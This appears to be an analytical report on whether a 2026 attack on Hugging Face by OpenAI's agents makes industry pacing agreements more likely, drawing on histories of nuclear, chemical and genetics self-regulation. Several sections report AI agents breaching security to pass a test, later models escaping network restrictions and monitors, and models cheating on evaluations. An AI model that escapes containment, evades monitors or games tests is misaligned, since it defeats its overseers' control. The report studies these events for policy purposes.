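According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the power it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not separate its contribution from that of regulation or better equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently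 and questioned whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has a higher opinion of INPO, calling its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

Utilities had a reason to follow much of INPO's advice whatever the others did, because a safer reactor usually runs for more of the year. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A pacing agreement would lack this advantage because it would ask AI developers to slow down so that their rivals would too. INPO never asked utilities to produce less electricity for that reason.

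### Bhopal and promises without penalties

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt other chemical companies, because most Americans did not distinguish one from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts.

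Responsible Care had over 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to cut its pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association could expel a member but had not done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

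In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using US government records of toxic releases by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A raw comparison would have been misleading, because big plants pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release in its part of the industry that year, and calculated

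relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

They put the result on a standard scale, where a positive score meant a plant was dirtier than its peers. They scored each company by averaging its plants' scores, giving larger plants more weight. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, to rule out fixed differences between companies. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, though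 the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

The result has other possible explanations. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. Responsible Care may also have drawn attention to companies outside it. That would fit the industry's overall record, which improved faster after 1990, with toxicity-weighted emissions falling by nearly half over the decade. The study measured routine pollution, so it cannot show whether members became less likely to cause another Bhopal.

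Even so, the result is a warning about voluntary codes. A poor performer can join to benefit from the group's reputation, and an unchecked member can do little beyond the paperwork. The oil spill commission cites a more favourable analysis, in which executives from leading chemical companies pressed laggards at industry meetings to improve. That pressure may have been real, but King and Lenox found no sign that it reduced emissions.

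By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has written that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). If so, two outside researchers using public data helped bring about improvements that a decade of self-assessment had not.

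### The genetic research pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg made such a molecule using a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed further experiments.

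By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the work that had raised the alarm, also signed the request. It covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

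About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued the rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and the riskiest required airlocks and showers for people leaving the laboratory. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money.

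The feared dangers did not appear. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. With hindsight the pause was probably unnecessary, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and they lost little by pausing.

Berg thinks the pause worked because the scientists raised the problem themselves, acted quickly and openly, and finished before a permanent opposition formed. They also wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. He doubts that the same approach would settle disputes "beset with economic self-interest". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between commercial hopes and safety from the start, in the 1970s. But most products came after the mid-1980s, so few of the scientists at Asilomar had a business to protect.

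### How often does a disaster change policy?

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful event that makes people pay attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that their political effects differ a good deal. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the visible damage caused an outcry that ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The effects of Three Mile Island were harder to see, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. That accident therefore had less concrete political results (Birkland), and nuclear companies changed more than the law did.

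The law passed after the Exxon Valdez spill stayed in force, but the oil industry's voluntary commitments faded. Companies had promised substantial money for research into cleaning up spills, and the oil spill commission found that they soon forgot these promises.

In later work, Birkland finds that governments only rarely learn from disasters, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. He calls many official "lessons learned" reports "fantasy documents" because officials write them in a hurry to meet a political need.

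The broadest test is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether countries with unusually frequent or severe natural disasters in 2007–2011 improved their disaster policies more than others in 2011–2015. About three-quarters of the 85 countries studied reported some progress, but those that had suffered more disasters than usual did no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. The governments scored their own progress, and floods, unlike industrial accidents, have no culprit to regulate. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a shock produces reform just because some famous ones did.

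### Why some cooperation lasted

A shared reputation brought both the utilities and the chemical companies together, so it cannot explain why the utilities achieved more. The clearest difference is that a utility doing very little had to face expert inspectors, an insurer, and a regulator that Rees called the "gorilla in the closet", while a chemical company doing very little filled in its own report. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it.

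Two cases cannot prove this, especially since there were fewer nuclear utilities than chemical companies and regulation protected the utilities from competition. That protection may have mattered less than it seems, because INPO reports that its members kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors.

The 1974 pause held with much less enforcement. It covered a short list of experiments and was due to end with a conference, and leading researchers in the field had signed the appeal. By the time the scientists needed rules that would last for years, the NIH could use its control of funding to support those rules.

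### Where AI developers differ

Cooperation should be easier because there are only a handful of frontier developers. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common good to do more than their share. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be an example. But a small group also makes it harder to share lessons anonymously. INPO removes a plant's name before sharing a lesson with other plants, but in a group of five AI developers, the others could often guess which one had the accident. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets and antitrust law to make INPO hard to copy even in the oil industry, and AI developers face both problems.

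AI also changes much faster than reactors do. INPO inspects fixed sites that use a small number of known designs, and one inspection takes five or six weeks. OpenAI released three models in September 2026. INPO took nearly a decade, from its founding to the Peach Bottom dismissals, to show that it had real power. Developers that want a similar body would have to give it authority much sooner and let its inspectors stay permanently, as METR's staff have begun to do at Anthropic.

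Inspectors of AI developers would also have a weaker threat behind them than nuclear inspectors do. Three Mile Island stopped the nuclear industry from growing, but AI developers kept releasing models after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The US government showed that it can intervene when it placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June, but no federal agency has standing power to inspect AI developers and shut them down, as the NRC does with nuclear plants.

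An AI developer that pauses might also lose customers to foreign rivals, a risk an American utility doesn't face when it closes a reactor for repairs. *Our history* describes how nuclear operators cooperate across borders through a world association with centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. This is an encouraging sign that rival countries can share safety information, but the association does not limit how many reactors any of them builds.

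Even INPO has trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the benefits and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. An agreement among today's leading AI developers could meet the same resistance from start-ups, which would have little reason to feel responsible for an accident at OpenAI.

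## Do such incidents make pacing agreements more likely?

Incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably make pacing agreements somewhat more likely, because they change what executives and their staff will support in public. They do much less to reduce the competition between companies and countries that makes such agreements hard to reach. The attack also came in a year when AI was advancing very fast and the US government was already holding back some models, so its effect is easy to overstate.

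### How an incident could help

An incident can move people who have known about a danger for years without doing much about it. By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, Axios reports. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, finds this hard to understand, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like this. But Alexander has come to think most people will not accept an obvious problem until it happens, which gives him some hope that they may pay attention once it does.

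Altman's remark is weak evidence by itself. He had already mentioned slowing down in a post in June, and a company under scrutiny can easily sound concerned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out his views before and after the attack, so it is easier to see what changed for him. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he writes that he had previously thought it too early to force developers to slow down, though he wanted them to prepare for it. After the attack, he thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix severe misalignment, and that its rivals should check whether they had to do the same.

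Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. On 12 September he endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about an hour after Amodei published it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). It is unclear from Musk's comment, "Dario is right", whether the attack influenced his endorsement.

An incident can also show worried people that others share their worry. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, sees the employees' statement of 28 July as a way for companies to learn that their rivals might also stop if everyone else did. Alexander adds that the statement let staff know their executives approved of supporting a slowdown.

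The statement had much more support in some companies than in others. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and got these rough figures, which Mowshowitz quotes:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Half of these signers worked for Anthropic, which had already called for a way to slow down, so the statement was less reassuring about Google than about Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had not signed by the end of July. But on 12 September he said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work. By then the companies had also privately discussed setting up a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

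Good evidence suggests that at least one rival treated OpenAI's accident as its own problem. At the end of August, Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Amodei asked the same of every frontier developer two weeks later. Companies don't usually respond this way to a competitor's failure, and Anthropic could have presented itself as the safer choice instead.

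Governments may also find it easier to act after an incident. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes talks to policymakers commented that policymakers know they can't tell which risks matter, so credible public warnings "give them cover" to do more. Another reader doubted that the employees' statement would have any effect, because the United States does not want to give international bodies control over a technology with military uses. That reader compared the signers to the physicists who built nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them.

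The sceptical reader seemed to be right in mid-September. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes President Trump blaming "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen. But with the midterm elections 51 days away, some lawmakers begged the House Speaker to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, Berkowitz reports. At the end of the month Trump signed the White House Accord, which asked companies for audits but set no limit on their pace. Officials seem to have found it easier to ask for more safety checks, but not to ask anyone to slow down.

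Alexander's main argument for acting on the first clear sign is about timing. In 2023, some people wanted to save a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. Alexander thinks that time has arrived. Better AI will always be a year away, so the same argument could justify waiting forever. A slowdown would also take a long time to coordinate, so developers that start talking only when they urgently need one will be too late.

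Developers can work on the slow parts of a pacing agreement, such as inspection and legal permission, before they know exactly what to limit. The best objection is that an agreement designed too early could limit the wrong thing. A limit based on the size of training runs, for example, would have missed much of the effect reinforcement learning had on the July agents. But this is mainly a reason to wait before setting the limits themselves.

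Events since July support Alexander. Euronews reports that more than four months after OpenAI's admission, the two companies most in favour of pacing still could not agree on how to measure progress or when to slow down. Alexander had urged developers to say publicly that they would join a coordinated slowdown, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. Huamani reports that the lawsuit came six days after the chief executives' statements, before the companies had announced any shared limit.

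### Why an incident might change little

People can agree that an incident was alarming and still use it to argue for what they already wanted. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a burst of competing proposals in the week after OpenAI's admission:

- On 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that open-weight models would give defenders better tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter in support of open models.
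- On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models.
- On 28 July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access to superintelligence would protect people from a few companies or governments controlling it.
- The employees' statement appeared the same day.

Hugging Face also drew a lesson that suited its business, which benefits when more people use open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, shared posts claiming that a Chinese open-weight model had made a "heroic stand" against OpenAI's agents. Alexander points out that the model only helped to analyse the attack afterwards.

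Some of these proposals are compatible. OpenAI signed the letter on open weights and also endorsed the employees' statement. But open weights conflict with pacing, because a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. An agreement among companies with closed models would lose much of its value if open models caught up.

Developers might instead fix their sandboxes and decide that the problem has gone away. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave that conclusion some support in July 2026, when he warned against claiming that the attack had shown current alignment methods to be useless. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the attack revealed little about models that had received it. Alexander thought this was a useful caution but noted that Shlegeris was only guessing about the training.

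There is good reason to doubt that security alone will be enough. Perez wrote that no company has a robust solution, and Platformer cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. In September, another OpenAI model escaped despite the company's new defences, though the new monitors detected it far sooner than OpenAI had noticed the July agents. Better containment is good, but it may make an agreement less likely, because developers that feel safer have less reason to make concessions.

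The financial incentives to race remain, and in some ways have grown. By August, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Pausing training would not stop those sales, but a rival with a better model could take some of them. ABC News names competition, profit and the upcoming share offerings among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

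OpenAI's postponed share sale is the clearest sign that companies' incentives can change. Altman said OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company, but he may have had other reasons, and OpenAI still has to satisfy its existing investors. Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that it was unclear how the two companies' promises to slow down would affect their share offerings. The article's title suggests that customers may also worry about relying on a supplier that plans to improve its products more slowly.

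Developers can also slow down at the same time without agreeing to. In mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier was "sort of paused". He compared it to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. Without one, any of them was free to speed up again.

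### China and the size of the lead

An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese developers, and Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But if American companies are nine months ahead, a nine-month pause would use up their whole lead, and they would probably want to keep some of it. A pause of a year or more would therefore require China to slow down as well.

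The lead may be shorter than nine months in some areas. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI's admission, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), at about 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Front-end coding is a narrow skill, so the result does not prove that China had caught up in general. But American companies learned about the dangers of racing and the strength of their competition in the same week.

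Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could start with only the United States and China. That would be easier than a global agreement, but still hard. Hashim points out that nobody knows whether Chinese companies see the risks the same way, and that each country would always wonder whether the other was secretly cheating. An accident at an American company does little to resolve either question. Chinese officials might see it as evidence that American companies are careless and that China has no need to slow down.

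### Is pacing an attempt at regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to benefit themselves, often by burdening smaller competitors. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since well before the attack. In October 2025 he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

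Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. In August 2026 he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American driver-licensing office, notorious for its queues), with models waiting for approval while Chinese developers carried on. He and his allies also object to leaving such powerful technology in a few hands, whereas he sees Amodei as believing that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute.

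Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that earn or spend less than a certain amount. Kahn also thinks Sacks exaggerates the harm. San Francisco restaurants have to follow many rules, which is probably easier for big chains than for small restaurants, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn adds that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than American ones.

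The exemptions address only part of the accusation, because they protect small start-ups but not a company about to reach the frontier, which would then face the same limits as the leaders. If everyone at the frontier has to slow down, the leaders may find it easier to stay ahead. Pacing could therefore help Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere.

On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Since then, OpenAI has paused some work and dropped a planned release, and Anthropic has delayed its next training run. These setbacks have fallen only on the companies themselves, and a company interested only in capturing its regulator would have little reason to accept them. But they are small compared with the companies' growth, and neither company has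 promised to keep pacing itself if a rival overtakes it.

Even if the accusation is wrong, it makes an agreement less likely, because officials who believe it have a reason to refuse the antitrust waiver that a joint slowdown probably needs. The accusation also has little to do with whether AI is dangerous, since a company can profit from a true warning.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether a disaster leads governments to coordinate. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them. AI is a harder problem because far more people have a financial interest in it,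 and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concluded that if governments could not coordinate on gain-of-function research after a disaster, they would not coordinate on AI.

He considered two replies. The first was that AI may need only modest help from governments, which he said he did not really understand. The second was that sensible advisers may have been too junior in 2021 and may have more influence by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for the second reply, but thought that anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in future.

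Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that governments had acted on other threats, such as the Y2K computer bug and terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if no government acted, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. A third ran a prediction market, which stood at 7%, on whether a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

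Soares has been mostly right about governments. No country has limited the pace of AI in response to the July attack. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely until major incidents occur. The readers were closer to the truth about companies, although the pauses so far have lasted weeks instead of years. The 7% estimate now looks much too low, because many senior researchers signed the employees' statement and alarm was widespread inside their companies.

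The comparison with COVID-19 is also misleading in one respect, because the July attack changed AI companies' behaviour within days despite doing almost no lasting harm. The amount of harm probably matters less than who has to act. A handful of companies could pause their own work without asking anyone, while a ban on gain-of-function research needs many governments to agree. A pacing agreement is somewhere in between, since it needs only a few companies but probably also permission from at least one government.

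Soares was glad that the employees' 2026 statement existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". But he thought it played down both the chance that AI could destroy humanity and the chance that society might need to stop rather than merely "pace".

Shlegeris made a more specific forecast in 2024, when he doubted that developers would slow down if they caught an AI trying to escape. OpenAI has faced something close to this at least twice. On 27 June 2026, before the attack, staff learned that agents were moving through the company's network and let the test continue, which is what Shlegeris feared. On 20 September, after a model got past a network restriction, OpenAI abandoned the training run and paused work on its most capable models.

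The difference between June and September is some of the best evidence that the attack changed OpenAI's behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because by September the company had stronger models, new monitoring rules and far more people watching it, and had just disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on federal government websites. Still, Shlegeris seems to have been right about a developer that had not yet had a public disaster, but too pessimistic about one that had. His doubt may also apply to longer slowdowns, since OpenAI restarted its work after about four weeks.

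*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an online discussion from 2024 or earlier, contains a more hopeful forecast. One contributor expected a warning shot to be good enough if an AI clearly tried to defeat its security in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. An AI that only talked about escaping, or sometimes wrote insecure code, would not be convincing. The July attack met only part of this standard, because the agents defeated security measures in order to pass a test, so people could blame the test.

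*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* offers an explanation for such mixed reactions. It argues that when a shock changes someone's mind, most of the thinking was done beforehand. Its author had spent years considering what different AI abilities would mean, so when ChatGPT arrived, the conclusions were already worked out. Other warning shots failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening. This explanation fits the summer of 2026 quite well. The people who acted fastest had been working on AI safety for years, and those who had spent years opposing regulation mostly continued to.

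### What can be credited to the attack?

Almost every idea in the debate about pacing is older than the attack. Alaga and Schuett published their plan for joint pauses in 2023 and cited earlier calls for a moratorium. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI raised the possibility of slowing down together. That month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move slowly compared with AI. On 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, protesters marched through San Francisco under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". Hassabis proposed an industry body to test frontier models on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

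The government had started to intervene as well. It restricted Anthropic's most powerful models in June and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By the time OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, developers already knew that officials might delay their products. That risk could have made an industry agreement more attractive to them even without the Hugging Face attack.

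Other events also drew attention at the time. Amodei also cited the faster progress of AI, and Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, writes that the attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation together captured public attention.

The table separates the steps by how directly they can be traced to the attack.

| Step in 2026 | What was happening before 21 July? | Evidence that the attack mattered |
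| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's search for similar incidents | No such search is known | Strong: it began two days after OpenAI's admission |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Work on Astra, which the company later judged might be too dangerous | Strong: Altman said the attack forced the pause |
| Employees' statement, 28 July | Anthropic had made much the same argument in June | Moderate: some signers mentioned recent events, but the statement did not |
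| Chief executives' statements, 12 September | Two of the companies had already raised the idea | Moderate: Amodei named the attack as one of two reasons |
| White House Accord, 29 September | The government was already reviewing and delaying models | Weak: many other pressures were at work |

The evidence is strongest for steps a company took alone and weakest for those involving several companies or a government. This is partly because joint decisions have more causes, so each is harder to isolate. But it also fits the view that an incident gives companies a reason to fix their own problems before it gives them a reason to trust their rivals.

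The attack probably accounts for the timing and much of the detail. Without it, Anthropic might not have found its own break-ins until much later, and Amodei would have had to rely on a forecast instead of an actual event. The developers would probably have been discussing a slowdown in the autumn anyway, because AI was still speeding up.

### Do frequent incidents build pressure or dull it?

So far, repeated incidents seem to have made developers more cautious. OpenAI's second pause was longer and covered more of its work than the first, and Anthropic responded more strictly to its October incidents than to earlier, more serious ones.

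Each incident that does little harm may make the public and politicians less frightened of the next one. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people do not tolerate airline crashes, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures".

A simple calculation shows how this could happen even to a sensible person. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI escapes are dangerous or that they are mostly a nuisance. If they are dangerous, 10% of them will cause serious harm. If they are a nuisance, only 1% will. These numbers are invented for the example. After *n* harmless escapes, the probability that escapes are dangerous is

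0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

One harmless escape lowers the probability only slightly, from 50% to about 48%, but ten lower it to about 28%. The person is much less worried after ten warnings, even though they remembered them all and reasoned sensibly.

The calculation is wrong because it treats every escape as equally informative. An escape by a weak model in July reveals little about how much harm a stronger one could do a year later. Judging whether the danger is growing requires looking at how the incidents are changing, for example whether agents are cooperating more or hiding their actions better, and not just counting the harmless ones.

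New information about an old incident can therefore do more to prompt calls for a slowdown than another incident of the same kind. When METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the attack was six weeks old and most people thought they understood it. Platformer reports that the new details started another round of calls for a slowdown. By then nearly 1,400 people had signed the employees' statement. Amodei cited METR's report when he described the attack in September.

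Pressure also depends on developers continuing to look for and disclose incidents. Beth Barnes of METR argued that OpenAI deserved some credit for testing models with their refusals turned down, which is risky for the company but shows everyone what the models can do. She also praised it for not training its models to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning. If disclosure brings only punishment, companies have a reason to run fewer tests, and the public may mistake a lack of reports for progress.

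In one encouraging case, repeated harm has led to better behaviour across the industry. After a series of suicides and lawsuits involving chatbots, the research group Transluce tested several generations of models on 690,853 simulated users in distress. It found that the leading developers' current models never explicitly endorsed suicide, while a few older ones had done so in 2% to 3% of cases. Platformer thinks the risk of being sued helped cause this improvement. But each company could make its own chatbot safer without waiting for the others or falling behind them.
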